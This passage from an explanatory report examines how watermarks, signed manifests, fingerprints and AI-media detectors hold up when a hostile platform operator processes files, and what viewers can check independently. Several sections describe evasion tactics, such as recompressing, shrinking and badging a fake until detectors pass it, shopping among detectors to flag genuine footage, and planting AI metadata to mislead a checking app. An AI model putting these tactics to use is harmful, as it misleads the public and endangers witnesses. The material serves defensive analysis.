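A watermark can be more useful as a pointer than as a label. If the payload is a record number in a manifest store run by another company, a validator can decode it from a copy whose manifest has been stripped and retrieve the manifest through a lookup interface that C2PA has defined. The operator can't delete the other company's copy. By mid-September 2026, according to Kazempourradi and colleagues, C2PA's list of methods for this kind of lookup had 53 entries, 44 watermarks and 9 fingerprints.

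A fingerprint also works for old photographs and files that have lost their watermark. Its weakness is false matches, which increase with the size of the database. With an error rate of one in ten million per comparison, a search through ten million pictures would return about one wrong match. At that error rate, the best method in Kazempourradi and colleagues' benchmark recognised 75.5 per cent of altered copies, and the best one licensed for free commercial use recognised 65.0 per cent.

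They also tried both methods on the same damaged images, and at least one worked for 69 per cent. The methods can interfere with each other. Adding a watermark changed one standard fingerprint, the ISCC, so much that 62 per cent of images no longer matched their unmarked versions. A company that uses both should therefore fingerprint the picture after marking it. Kazempourradi and colleagues' watermark tests covered routine processing, so a hostile operator could presumably do more damage.

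The recovered record identifies where the original came from. It can't show that the copy on the screen is faithful to the original, since the operator may have altered the copy without disabling the watermark. The viewer has to compare the two, which is easier if the store kept a thumbnail.

A store is also a privacy risk for a witness. Researchers have reconstructed recognisable pictures from some fingerprints, and C2PA manifests include the fingerprint, so anyone who reads the manifest might learn roughly what the picture showed.

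### Twenty combinations out of sixty

Young and colleagues worked out how much certainty signed manifests, watermarks and fingerprints can give together. They assumed that a company had signed a file on its own secure servers, watermarked it, fingerprinted it and stored the manifest, then listed what a checker might find. The manifest could match, not match or be missing. The watermark and the fingerprint could each be unreadable or lead to a stored record that matched, didn't match or had gone missing, and the checker might also fail to get an answer. Of the 60 resulting combinations, 20 give high confidence that the file is the one the company signed.

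The 20 combinations that give high confidence fall into two groups. In 16 of them, the file arrives with a valid manifest whose hash matches, and the watermark and fingerprint results make no difference. In the other four, the attached manifest is missing or wrong, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. Fingerprints never give high confidence by themselves. The combinations are not equally likely, so 20 out of 60 doesn't mean that a third of real files would pass.

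Both routes to high confidence require an exact hash match, so a recompressed video cannot reach high confidence, whatever the watermark or fingerprint result. Nearly every platform recompresses nearly every video posted to it. The second route helps only when a file has lost its manifest but its protected bytes are unchanged.

Showing the public only high-confidence results, as Young and colleagues at Microsoft recommend, would protect the witness, because a forged or accidental watermark on a compressed clip would never be reported as a finding. But it would also protect the platform's owner, because a SynthID mark in a compressed copy of the bribe video is low-confidence evidence by this standard, even though it is the best evidence there is. The same sort of evidence helped Lead Stories expose the De Niro picture. The rule suits an automatic badge in a feed, but a person who chooses to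 use a checking service should also get the weaker result, with a plain explanation of what it can't show.

### A signed record that leaves out the AI

If the owner has an ordinary editing program sign a new record that omits the bribe video's AI origin, a surviving watermark would contradict that record. Nemecek and colleagues tested whether anyone would notice the contradiction.

The researchers made 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL and prepared seven versions of the set, 3,500 images in all. The first version had neither watermark nor manifest, and the second had only the Pixel Seal watermark. The third had the watermark and an honest manifest that declared the AI origin. The fourth had the watermark and a manifest that mentioned only an edit in a photo program. The last three were like the fourth, except that the researchers first compressed the pictures in one, cropped them in another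 and imitated the effects of a screenshot in the last.

Every misleading manifest passed the cryptographic checks. The researchers submitted one of the pictures to the public Content Credentials Verify website, which does not look for watermarks. The site described the picture as AI-generated or as edited by a person, depending only on which manifest they had attached.

The researchers propose a program that compares the manifest with the watermark and reports a contradiction when a valid manifest doesn't mention AI but the pixels contain an AI watermark. It sorted all 3,500 images correctly, including the 2,000 with misleading manifests. The perfect score is not very surprising, because every marked image scored above 0.9 and unmarked ones averaged about 0.5, which made them easy to separate. The more useful finding is that the comparison is easy to make and, as far as the researchers know,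 no deployed tool makes it.

The researchers signed the manifests with certificates they had issued to themselves, so the website warned that it didn't recognise the issuer. They expect that a certificate from a recognised editing program would remove the warning but leave the contradiction. They used only one strong watermark, knew which payload to look for, and did not test any social media platform. If the owner removes the watermark first, only the misleading manifest remains and the comparison finds nothing wrong.

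The check also treats the watermark as correct whenever the two signals disagree. If an operator adds an AI watermark to the witness's clip and has an editing program sign the result, the check would report an AI picture with a misleading record, and the operator could publish that finding as proof. Anyone who gets such a result should treat it as a reason to look for the original.

### The owner's fake and the witness's footage

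If the owner made the bribe video with a tool that adds SynthID and simply posted it, the mark would probably survive the platform's own processing, and anyone could download the video and ask Gemini about it. Trump's account has posted marked pictures this way. An owner who plans ahead can use an open model or try to remove the mark. *MarkNull* tested only still pictures, so SynthID marks in video may not be equally weak, but a politician whose career depended on the mark would be unwise to count on it surviving.

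The politician could also ask the company behind the tool whether it generated the clip. Gowal and colleagues describe keeping fingerprints of generated pictures in a database, in addition to watermarking them. If the company does this for video, it may be able to recognise the clip even after the platform's owner has destroyed the watermark. The company would have to be willing to answer, and it would have to check soon, because such databases are expensive and companies may delete entries after a set time.

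The operator may instead announce that its scan of the witness's clip found an AI watermark. The first question is whose watermark it is. If the operator means its own mark, which no one else can read, the announcement is no more reliable than the operator's word. If it means SynthID, the witness can run the original file through Google's public check. If the platform's copy has the mark and the original doesn't, that suggests someone added it after the upload.

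The operator could reply that the witness removed the mark from the "original", and research on watermark removal makes that claim plausible. A signature from the witness's phone would be the best rebuttal. Without one, the witness needs evidence from outside the file, such as a second person's video of the same soldiers.

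## How reliable are AI detectors on files a platform has processed?

When a file has no signed record and no readable watermark, an AI detector is the last automatic check. It works without any mark from the file's maker, but viewers usually get the copy it checks from the operator.

### What a detector learns

A detector's developer doesn't choose its clues. Training strengthens whatever best separates the real examples from the AI-made ones.

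Generators typically build a picture by enlarging a small internal version and removing noise from it. Both steps leave faint patterns in the finest detail (the high frequencies), and many detectors rely on these patterns. Others put a small classifier on top of a large, general-purpose vision model, or measure how a video changes from frame to frame. The newest kind is a vision-language model, a chatbot that accepts pictures and can explain its verdict. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) describes an AI picture of the pope with a rainbow flag. Three vision-language models recognised it as AI-made and three specialised detectors missed it, probably because the picture was technically clean but the scene was odd. A model that judges by plausibility may also label real pictures of unlikely-seeming events as fake.

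According to *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026), video detectors score above 97 per cent on older benchmarks partly because the real and fake clips there differ in frame rate or compression format. Learning these incidental differences won't help a detector judge the bribe video.

### What compression does to the clues

Compression saves space by discarding detail that people hardly notice, which is where many of the clues detectors use are found. *FAIR* (2026) describes it as a low-pass filter, which keeps broad shapes and removes fine texture. Heavy JPEG compression also adds a grid of small blocks that can confuse a detector. Shrinking a picture merges neighbouring pixels. A screenshot often both resizes and compresses a picture, because it redraws it at the screen's resolution and saves it as a new file.

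Liu and colleagues show the effect on one AI-generated frame. It initially had faint, scattered edges across smooth areas such as sky and smoke, but these disappeared after 20 rounds of simulated re-encoding. In both this frame and the matching real one, the remaining edges followed the outline of the main object and the compression software's blocks.

### VendorBench-100

*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 tools on the same 100 pictures in July 2026. Five were commercial services, seven were vision-language models and 24 were free open-source detectors. The pictures included 21 genuine photographs and 79 fakes chosen to be difficult, such as face swaps, frames from video generators and real photos with small AI edits.

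A program that always answered "fake" would be 79 per cent accurate on this set. The researchers therefore ranked the tools by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect tool and 0 for one no better than chance. A tool gets a high MCC only if it does well on both the fakes and the genuine pictures.

| Tool | Type | Fakes caught | Genuine photos flagged | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
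| Neural Defend | Commercial | 77 of 78 (no verdict on one) | 3 of 21 | 0.88 |
| Reality Defender | Commercial | 66 of 79 | 2 of 21 | 0.65 |
| Gemini | Vision-language model | 41 of 79 | 1 of 21 | 0.39 |
| Hive | Commercial | 24 of 79 | 0 of 21 | 0.29 |
| DRCT | Open-source | 28 of 79 | 2 of 21 | 0.23 |
| GLM-5.2 | Vision-language model | 71 of 79 | 21 of 21 | −0.15 |

The median MCC was 0.32 for the commercial services, 0.20 for the vision-language models and 0.06 for the open-source detectors. Some tools had badly chosen thresholds. DRCT, for example, usually gave fakes higher scores than genuine photos, but its preset threshold was so strict that it missed most of the fakes.

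Hive, the service that Lead Stories used on the De Niro picture, flagged none of the 21 genuine photos here but missed more than two thirds of the fakes, so an alarm from Hive is much more informative to a fact-checker than a pass. Even an alarm should be treated with some caution, because a tool that wrongly flags 13 per cent of genuine photos in the long run would still clear all 21 about one time in twenty.

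Most of the pictures were small and heavily compressed, like those people find on social media, and 78 measured 256 pixels or less on the longer side. The study didn't test the tools on larger, cleaner copies of the same pictures, so its results can't show how much the processing reduced each tool's accuracy.

### Pictures before and after sharing

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, did make that comparison. They sent 10,000 genuine and 10,000 AI-made images through eight services, including Telegram, WhatsApp, Facebook, Instagram and X, between two and six times each. Separately, they scanned or photographed the images from printouts, screens and projections. They then ran 17 detectors and ten vision-language models on every version. These are the shares of AI-made images that some of them caught:

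| Detector | Original file | After sharing | After scanning or re-photographing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 98% | 1% | 2% |
| DIRE | 90% | 90% | 1% |
| DRCT | 94% | 93% | 64% |
| AIDE | 79% | 75% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 79% | 69% |

After images were shared, SAFE classified nearly all of them as real, including 99 per cent of the genuine ones. DIRE was unaffected by the eight services' compression but almost useless on scanned or re-photographed images. So processing doesn't make every detector fail, but a good score on clean files isn't enough to predict which ones will.

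DRCT looks much better here than in VendorBench-100, where it caught only 28 of 79 fakes. Li and colleagues first trained nearly all the detectors, including DRCT, on part of their own collection, so the test pictures resembled ones it had been trained on. Someone who downloads the published version gets a detector without this extra training on pictures like the ones they need to check.

Chrysidis and colleagues tested three specialised detectors and three vision-language models on images posted on X. They used Community Notes to find 10,866 AI-made images from 2023 to 2025, and added an equal number of genuine photos that users had posted with misleading captions. The tools were right 58 to 70 per cent of the time, and flagged 15 to 31 per cent of the genuine photos as AI-made.

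The detector RINE caught 75 per cent of the fakes from early 2023 but 39 per cent of those from late 2025, while false alarms stayed about the same. New generators leave different traces, which a detector trained on old ones misses. These figures may slightly exaggerate the decline, because some models may have seen the older pictures in training. The reference labels also came partly from an AI model, Gemma 3, though a manual check agreed with 91 per cent of the "AI-generated" image labels. Newer vision-language models are now available and may do better.

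### Video

Liu and colleagues published the hardest test of video detectors in November 2026. They re-encoded 10,000 clips, about 70 per cent of them fake, between one and 20 times each, using settings that imitated those of six platforms. To limit false accusations, they set each of 18 detectors to flag only 1 per cent of genuine videos. At that setting, none caught more than 15 per cent of the fakes.

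AUC helps to separate the causes. It is the chance that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random genuine file, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. WaveRep, the best detector at the 1 per cent setting, fell from an AUC of 0.93 before compression to close to 0.5 within five re-encodings. D3 stayed near 0.69 throughout, so it was robust to re-encoding but never very good.

The evidence is more encouraging for clips that the owner posts directly on the platform, which may be re-encoded only once. *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) reports an average AUC above 0.92 after a single round of fairly strong compression. However, the detector was tested by its own developers, and some of the generators, such as Google's Veo 2, are now old.

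Crisis footage is especially difficult for detectors. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies and used nine generators to continue each clip from its first frame. Seven conventional detectors had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.99 on public benchmarks but averaged between 0.44 and 0.57 on these generators.

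The researchers also took vision-language models that other teams had trained to detect AI video, in five configurations, and simulated a clip's journey through social media:

- On the original clips, the models caught 46 per cent of the fakes on average.
- After one change of compression format, they caught 30 per cent.
- When the researchers also halved the picture's width and height, the figure fell to 8 per cent.
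- When they added a news-style badge instead, it fell to 14 per cent.
- With all of these changes and only eight frames a second, it was 1.4 per cent.

Few platforms would cut a video to eight frames a second, but a hostile one could. Adding a news badge is more worrying because it doesn't change the scene. The detectors had apparently learned to associate news graphics with real footage.

A fake is also harder to catch if it starts from a real picture. The same models caught 71 per cent of the clips that one generator made from text alone, but 43 per cent of those it made from text and a real first frame. An owner making the bribe video would probably start with a photograph of the politician.

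### Audio

Audio researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags of genuine recordings. A rate of 50 per cent is no better than guessing. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) trained a detector on 36 properties of speech, and its error rate rose from 9.5 to 23.5 per cent on recordings that had gone through telephone-style compression. A simpler version used only four properties, all related to the lowest resonance of the vocal tract. Its error rate rose less, from 17.0 to 22.9 per cent, but after compression it was barely better than the full version.

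Some newer compression programs rebuild speech with a neural network, which helps calls over poor connections. AI speech generators often use the same kind of program to produce their final sound, so a genuine call can resemble a fake. Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, tested seven detectors on speech compressed this way. On one collection of recordings, one detector had an error rate of 1 per cent on the originals and 51 per cent on the compressed versions. Its developers had trained it with rebuilt speech as a stand-in for AI speech, so it had learned to treat the compression itself as a sign of forgery.

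Abdullah and colleagues retrained a detector on matched pairs of compressed and uncompressed recordings and cut the average error under neural compression from about 29 to 13 per cent. Retraining seems promising, but a developer has to anticipate the kind of compression, and an operator can change it without notice.

### Evasion on purpose

None of these tests included an attacker. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) describes one who changes only a strip of the picture, like the caption band on a meme, and designs the change to survive resizing and compression. Under this attack, detectors with an AUC near 0.99 on clean files became much less accurate and often gave the wrong answer with high confidence.

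Developers can make detectors harder to fool. Young and colleagues report that in Microsoft's experiments, attackers who could see only a detector's answers fooled it 41 per cent of the time before Microsoft trained it on attacked images, and 2 per cent afterwards. They recommend restricting access to detectors, as with watermark decoders, and withholding confidence scores, because an attacker can use the scores to see whether each small change is helping. But an operator with its own copy of a detector can query it without limit.

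### Microsoft's 95 per cent and its paradox

Young and colleagues also give the best-known favourable estimate. They speculate (their word) that Microsoft's image and video detectors could be about 95 per cent accurate or better on known generators, provided nobody has manipulated the file to fool the detectors. They say off-the-shelf image detectors do much worse. The estimate doesn't separate missed fakes from false alarms, and a hostile platform violates the condition about manipulation.

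Young and colleagues describe a paradox in which better accuracy makes a detector's remaining mistakes more damaging, because people trust it more. A tool that is almost always right can settle an argument even when it is wrong, whereas few people would ruin a career over a verdict from a tool that is wrong a third of the time. Young and colleagues worry most about fakes that a trusted detector passes as real, but a false alarm would be just as bad for the witness.

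### What an alarm is worth

How often an alarm is right depends heavily on how common fakes are:

share of alarms that are right = (fakes caught) ÷ (fakes caught + genuine files flagged)

In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) scanned election-related images on X, Bluesky and Reddit and estimated the synthetic share at about 5.6 per cent in their introduction and 5.86 per cent in their results. At 5.6 per cent, 10,000 images would include 560 synthetic and 9,440 genuine. The table shows how four detectors would classify them. The first two rows use hypothetical rates, and the other two use rates from tests on social media images.

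| Detector | Synthetic images caught | Genuine images flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, flags 5% of genuine images | 532 | 472 | 53% |
| Catches 70%, flags 10% | 392 | 944 | 29% |
| GPT-5-mini, as Chrysidis and colleagues measured it (55% and 15%) | 308 | 1,422 | 18% |
| Livernoche and colleagues' own detector (78% and 0.8%) | 436 | 76 | 85% |

If a detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of genuine images and 95 per cent of fakes, nearly half its alarms are false, because genuine images are so much more common. The detector in the last row catches fewer fakes, but its alarms are far more reliable because it rarely flags genuine images. For a tool that scans everything, the false-alarm rate matters more than the share of fakes it catches.

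The calculation changes for a single file that people already have reason to doubt. Suppose the video is equally likely to be fake or genuine before testing. An alarm from the detector that catches 95 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine videos is then correct 95 per cent of the time. For the detector with rates of 70 and 10 per cent, the figure is about 88 per cent. Both results assume that the detectors' error rates hold for this file, and they may not hold after a platform has processed it.

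### How an operator gains from both kinds of error

To get the bribe video past detectors, the operator can shrink it, compress it several times, drop some frames and add a news logo, then run a detector on each version and publish one that passes. It can then invite journalists to test the video with an independent tool of their choice. A pass would look like outside confirmation, although many of the detectors in these studies would pass almost any fake processed this way.

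Some detectors can also mistake a witness's genuine footage for AI-generated video. People filming soldiers from a distance, perhaps at night, get the kinds of flaws that cause these errors. Liu and colleagues found that D3 flagged genuine clips with camera effects such as hunting autofocus or grainy low light more often than ordinary clips, by 39 percentage points. For two other detectors, the difference was about 20 points.

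The operator can also try several detectors until one flags the witness's genuine video as fake. If ten detectors each flagged 5 per cent of genuine videos and their errors were independent, at least one would flag the witness's video about 40 per cent of the time. Real detectors' errors overlap, which lowers the odds, but the operator can choose a detector that often flags genuine files. GLM-5.2, for example, flagged every genuine photo in VendorBench-100.

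An operator can discredit a witness's genuine picture without making a false statement about any detector. Young and colleagues describe feeding a genuine picture to an AI generator to get a similar synthetic one, which a detector then correctly identifies as AI-made. The operator could circulate the synthetic picture with the detector's report and let people conclude that the witness's original was also fake.

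Many viewers may be ready to believe that genuine footage is AI-generated. Li and colleagues asked their 192 volunteers which way they leaned when they couldn't decide about an image. Among those who had looked at subjects such as war, disasters and politics, 89 per cent said they leaned towards AI-generated. But in the test they accepted most of the AI images of those subjects as real, so the figure probably measures general suspicion better than it predicts how people judge a particular picture. In Liang and colleagues' study, reviewers judged genuine crisis videos to be generated 23 per cent of the time.

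On X, Community Notes contributors link to replies from Grok, the operator's own chatbot, as evidence. This is partly why Grok accounted for almost half of the mentions of particular AI systems in the notes on misleading images that Chrysidis and colleagues studied. In their test, Grok identified 52 per cent of the AI images and wrongly flagged 21 per cent of the genuine ones. As far as anyone knows, these errors were unintentional, but a hostile operator could add deliberate ones.

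### When a score still helps

Platform processing tends to make detectors rate fake pictures and videos as more likely to be real, so a "real" result on a platform's copy is very weak evidence that the file is genuine. A "fake" result can still be useful evidence if the detector rarely flags genuine files of the same kind. For example, Hive's detector flagged the De Niro picture as fake, and other evidence supported that result. With speech, compression can make detectors rate genuine recordings as more likely to be fake, so "fake" results need as much suspicion as "real" ones.

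A detector is most likely to be right on the least processed copy, so if the witness still has the original clip, a reporter should test that. When only the platform's copy exists, the reporter can run a control by uploading several clips known to be genuine, filmed on a similar phone in similar light, and testing the downloads. If the detector flags some of those too, its result for the witness's clip is weak evidence that the clip is fake. The control could mislead if the operator treats the witness's account differently from the reporter's.

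Detectors can also help estimate how many files are AI-generated. A researcher who knows a tool's error rates can correct for them across thousands of files, even without knowing which verdicts are wrong. Livernoche and colleagues' detector flagged 5.86 per cent of images, and correcting for missed fakes and false alarms raises the estimate to about 6.6 per cent. The same method could show whether one group of accounts posts more AI images than another, as long as the platform processes both groups' files alike.

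A detector built around one person may suit the bribe video best. *ExposeAnyone* (2026) describes a model of how a particular person's facial expressions match their speech. On videos of three well-known people made with OpenAI's Sora 2, it had an average AUC of 0.94, while earlier detectors failed. It also performed well on compressed video. That test covered only three people, and the method needs genuine footage of the person talking. Hours of such footage exist for a politician, so an expert could use the method on a suspected fake in which the politician speaks, but nobody has comparable footage of the soldiers in the witness's clip.

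## What can a viewer check without trusting the platform?

Few people who see the bribe video in a feed can ask an expert to compare it with hours of genuine footage. They have the post, a phone or computer, and perhaps a minute. Some of the checks they can do depend almost entirely on the operator, while others require only a clear view of the screen.

### Judging by eye

A viewer can examine a video closely without any tool, and the operator can do little to prevent this beyond lowering the picture quality. But people aren't very good at telling real videos from AI-generated ones. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults 18 short, silent videos of everyday scenes. Half were filmed, and half were generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. The participants classified 62.5 per cent correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.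 They chose each answer almost equally often, so they must have mistaken just over a third of the genuine videos for AI.

In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) report nearly the same score, 60 per cent, for 87 people who each judged 36 clips. Reviewers recognised 60 per cent of the generated clips in the crisis footage that Liang and colleagues collected. A viewer of the bribe video would have some extra help, such as knowing how the politician talks, but not enough to determine whether the video is real.

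Participants in Xue and colleagues' study predicted their own scores well on average, but overestimated their rank among other people by about 13 percentile points. Overconfident participants, who were surer of their answers than their results justified, were more willing to share the videos with family and friends and more inclined to call a video human-made. People who rated their own AI literacy highly were also more prone to overconfidence. These are correlations, but they suggest that the people most likely to pass on the bribe video see no reason to check it.

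### The platform's own label

An AI label depends entirely on the operator, and labels on other posts may also affect how viewers judge an unlabeled post.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested AI-image labels on 1,354 people, half from the United States and half from the EU. Everyone judged the same 24 simulated social media posts, which paired true and false claims with real and AI-made images. One group saw no labels, another saw a correct label on every AI image, and another saw labelling that was wrong on a third of the posts.

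Labels raised the chance that someone correctly rejected a false claim with an AI image from 82.1 to 84.9 per cent. But people who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs, which had no label, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images. Overall, they were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels.

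Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that people treat a label as a sign that a claim is false and a missing label as a sign that it is true. They expect a missing label to make AI fakes more believable too. That is plausible, but the experiment supports it only indirectly, because its clearest result on unlabelled posts concerns real photographs with false captions. The group with faulty labels did reject fewer AI-illustrated false claims than the group with perfect labels, but that would also happen if people had just not been given a useful warning.

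If the conclusion is right, a hostile operator would do best to label everyone else's AI content carefully. Viewers who had come to trust the labels would then be more likely to believe the operator's own unlabelled AI video.

The third group also saw two true posts whose real photographs were falsely labeled as AI, which is the witness's situation. Belief in those posts seemed to fall, but not by enough to rule out chance, perhaps because each person saw only two. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite earlier research by Hameleers and Marquart in which maliciously applied misinformation labels reduced the credibility of authentic content.

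YouTube can mark a video "Captured with a camera" when its Content Credential supports that, and Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* announces that Instagram will label camera-captured media too. Höltervennhoff and colleagues reasonably welcome YouTube's notice. But a hostile operator could put the same words on the bribe video, and a viewer whose copy contains no credential could not check them.

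### Checks built into the browser or phone

A viewer can rely less on the platform by using software that someone else wrote, such as a browser extension. The extension can search each of the platform's pages for pictures with manifests and display the result beside them. But it can examine only the files the platform sends, which usually have no manifest.

Google has begun to build watermark checks into its products. According to Techlicious, desktop Chrome users can right-click any image to check whether AI made it, and Circle to Search, an Android feature for searching whatever is on the screen, flags images with signs of AI. The right-click check needs no download, so an operator can't defeat it by removing the download button. Techlicious's description is a bit generous, though, because these checks can identify only AI images that have a mark they can read.

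An operator could make the browser check harder by delivering pictures in a form the browser doesn't recognise as images, or by changing the page often enough to break extensions. The simplest method is to push people into the platform's phone app, where browser extensions don't run. Circle to Search is harder to block because it works on other companies' apps. The platform's Android app could forbid screen captures, as many banking apps do, and that would probably block it. But users would notice, and losing screenshots would annoy millions of people who don't care about provenance.

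Who owns the checking tool also matters. Google owns both Chrome and YouTube, so a viewer who distrusts YouTube's operator gains little independence by checking a video with Chrome. For a video on X, Google is independent of the platform's operator, but Grok is not because it has the same owner as X.

### Separate checkers

A viewer can save a file and check it with a separate tool. The Content Credentials Verify website is of little use for a platform's copies because it reads only manifests. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's public checking tool also look for SynthID watermarks.

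Each tool has a narrow range. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the help page for the Gemini check, says that users must sign in and can check about ten images and ten videos a day, with each video shorter than 90 seconds. Other companies now use SynthID, but Gemini can detect the watermark only in content from Google's own tools. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced a similar limit on its checker in May and promised to work towards checks that cover several companies. The tool now accepts images, audio and PDFs, but its page doesn't list video.

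So a viewer has to guess which company's tool made a file, or try one checker after another. If the platform's owner made the bribe video with a Google tool, Gemini could probably recognise the copy on the platform. If the owner used OpenAI's developer tools, the upload would probably have removed the video's only mark, leaving no mark for a checker to find.

Google overstates what a negative result shows. It tells users on its help page that if Gemini finds no SynthID watermark, the file "wasn't created or edited by Google AI", but acknowledges on the same page that the watermark can become undetectable after many alterations. OpenAI is more careful, warning in its developer guide that a file with no detected signal may still have come from OpenAI, because someone stripped the metadata, the watermark degraded, or an older model made the file. A hostile operator could exploit Google's wording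 by removing the watermark from the bribe video and then inviting everyone to check it with Gemini.

A positive result also needs care because, according to Google, it means that Google's AI made or edited all or part of the file. For a video, Gemini identifies the portions where it found the mark, which might help a careful viewer notice that someone had run only a few seconds of a genuine clip through an AI editor.

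An operator who blocks downloads slows these checks but doesn't stop them, because a viewer can submit a screenshot or screen recording instead. Google advises cropping tightly around the picture.

### Origin Lens

Gemini and OpenAI's tool run on their companies' servers. *Origin Lens* (Loth, Conceicao Rosario and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source iPhone app that does much of the work on the viewer's phone. The app takes a picture from the phone or a web address, looks for a manifest, and checks its signature, certificates and hash. This takes less than half a second for a 12-megapixel photo on an iPhone 15 Pro. The app also searches the plain metadata for traces of AI tools, such as the settings that Stable Diffusion writes into its files. If it finds no manifest, it sends the picture to an outside service that looks for watermarks. It also offers an optional reverse image search,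 which is off by default.

The app shows its result as a colour:

| Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Green | A valid manifest from a signer the app trusts |
| Purple | A manifest or plain metadata that points to an AI tool |
| Red | A hash that doesn't match, a broken certificate chain or other signs of manipulation |
| Orange | No manifest, an expired certificate or a file the app couldn't fully read |

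Loth and colleagues examined each part of the app with STRIDE, a standard checklist of ways to attack software. The two main risks they found to the checking itself were that someone strips the manifest or forges a certificate. They also considered malformed files designed to corrupt the app's memory, and results that the phone might store insecurely. The app validates certificate chains to catch forgeries, and its core is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. If someone strips the manifest or photographs a screen, the app has only the weaker signals from metadata and watermarks. Loth and colleagues concede that the app's usefulness depends on how many companies adopt Content Credentials. They measured its speed but report no test of how often its colours are right or whether users understand them.

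On a platform that strips everything, the app would show orange for both a genuine photo and an unmarked fake. The threat analysis also doesn't discuss how an operator could get the witness's photo a worse colour. The operator could write Stable Diffusion settings into the photo's plain metadata, which anyone can edit, and the app would probably turn purple. It could also leave the phone's manifest attached to a compressed copy, so that the hash fails and the app turns red. Neither trick requires a key or any skill. If the viewer enters a web address, the app may have to fetch the picture from the platform again, and the operator could send it a different copy from the one in the viewer's feed.

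The app handles only still images, so neither the bribe video nor the witness's clip could go through it whole. The design is still useful because a viewer with the untouched original can verify its signature without contacting any company's server.

### What a remote check reveals

Loth and colleagues call Origin Lens "privacy-first", and it is, as long as the picture has a manifest. But pictures saved from social media rarely have one, so the app would automatically send nearly all of them to the outside watermark service. Loth and colleagues disclose this, but it would be better for the app to ask the user first, as it does before a reverse image search.

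Uploading a meme to check it carries little risk, but a witness's original clip may contain identifying details. Gemini requires an account, so Google could connect the clip to the person who asked about it, and a court or government might demand that information. The viewer can safely check an original with a validator that runs on their own device. A watermark check doesn't need the metadata, so for that the viewer can upload a screenshot or a copy with the metadata removed.

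### Looking for the original at its source

The check that depends least on the platform is to look for the file somewhere else. If the bribe video has a newspaper's logo, a viewer can look for the story on the newspaper's website. The platform is needed only to identify the supposed source, but the operator could crop out a real logo, add a false one or show links to the newspaper to fewer people. It could even change the newspaper's page if the viewer opened it in the platform app's built-in browser, which the operator controls. Typing the newspaper's address into a separate browser avoids this.

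A publisher that posts the same video on its own site publicly takes responsibility for it, which is stronger evidence than a label or a detector score. The video's absence from that site is informative only when the post names the publisher. A stranger's clip of soldiers, even a real one, is unlikely to be on a newspaper's site an hour after the event.

For clips without a named source, Google's help page suggests a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture. Someone who saw the kneeling soldiers might have found the old TikTok post or the fact check this way. However, the search company receives the picture, and a new fake has no earlier copies to find.

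### How many people check

There is little good evidence on how often people use these tools. Google reported that people had used the SynthID check in Gemini 50 million times and that it had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos, or about 2,000 marked items for every check. The ratio is only a rough guide, because Google had been adding watermarks for three years but had only recently opened the check, and most marked images probably never deceived anyone. Many of the checks must also have been on files without a Google watermark.

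The studies of human judgement also didn't measure whether people would open a checker on their own. Participants knew that some of the content was fake or false because the researchers asked them to look for it. People scrolling through a feed get no such warning, so a check that they must think to request will miss most of the audience for a convincing fake.

### If phones and browsers checked by default

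Automatic checks would reach people who never suspected anything. The browser or phone would check each picture as it loaded and show a warning when it found an AI mark. This would weaken the hostile operator more than any new label, because the warning would come from a company the operator doesn't control and appear while people viewed the operator's own pages. Browser makers would have to place the warning outside the area the page controls, since a page could draw a fake warning or a false badge.

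Checking manifests this way would take few resources, but it would help mainly on publishers' websites and other places that preserve manifests. Watermarks survive on social media but are awkward to check automatically. A decoder on every phone would be very vulnerable to oracle attacks. If phones sent every picture to a server instead, the company running the server could learn much of what its users look at.

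False alarms would also become routine. At the 0.1 per cent rate Google allowed in its robustness test, a person who scrolled past 500 genuine pictures a day would see a false warning about once every two days. If the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues is a guide, people would also start to trust whatever passed without a warning, including fakes from open-source models that add no mark. A browser that showed no warning on unmarked files would avoid accusing the witness, but might help the owner.

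Messaging apps may be a better place to start checking provenance. Some can deliver a file unchanged, and the app on the receiving phone could check the file before displaying it, without sending it anywhere. If a witness sent a signed original to relatives, they could then see a valid result without looking for one. This would not help much if the platform's operator also ran the messaging app, as Meta does with WhatsApp.

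Apple is moving partly in this direction. Apple (2026) says it will support SynthID and that iPhone 18 Pro users can view a signed "reference image" beside the ordinary version of a photo in the Photos app. Other companies can build the same comparison into their own apps. Gregory explains that Apple's servers develop the reference image from data the camera has signed, then add an Apple signature that is the same for every user and so doesn't identify the photographer. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports developers' objections that someone could still photograph a screen, and that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

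Users also have to switch to a special mode before taking the picture, and at launch they couldn't take reference images in China or with an iPhone 18 Pro in the EU. A platform that serves only its own compressed copies presumably wouldn't pass on the reference image, so the viewer would have to get it from the photographer.

### What viewers could learn about the bribe video and the witness's clip

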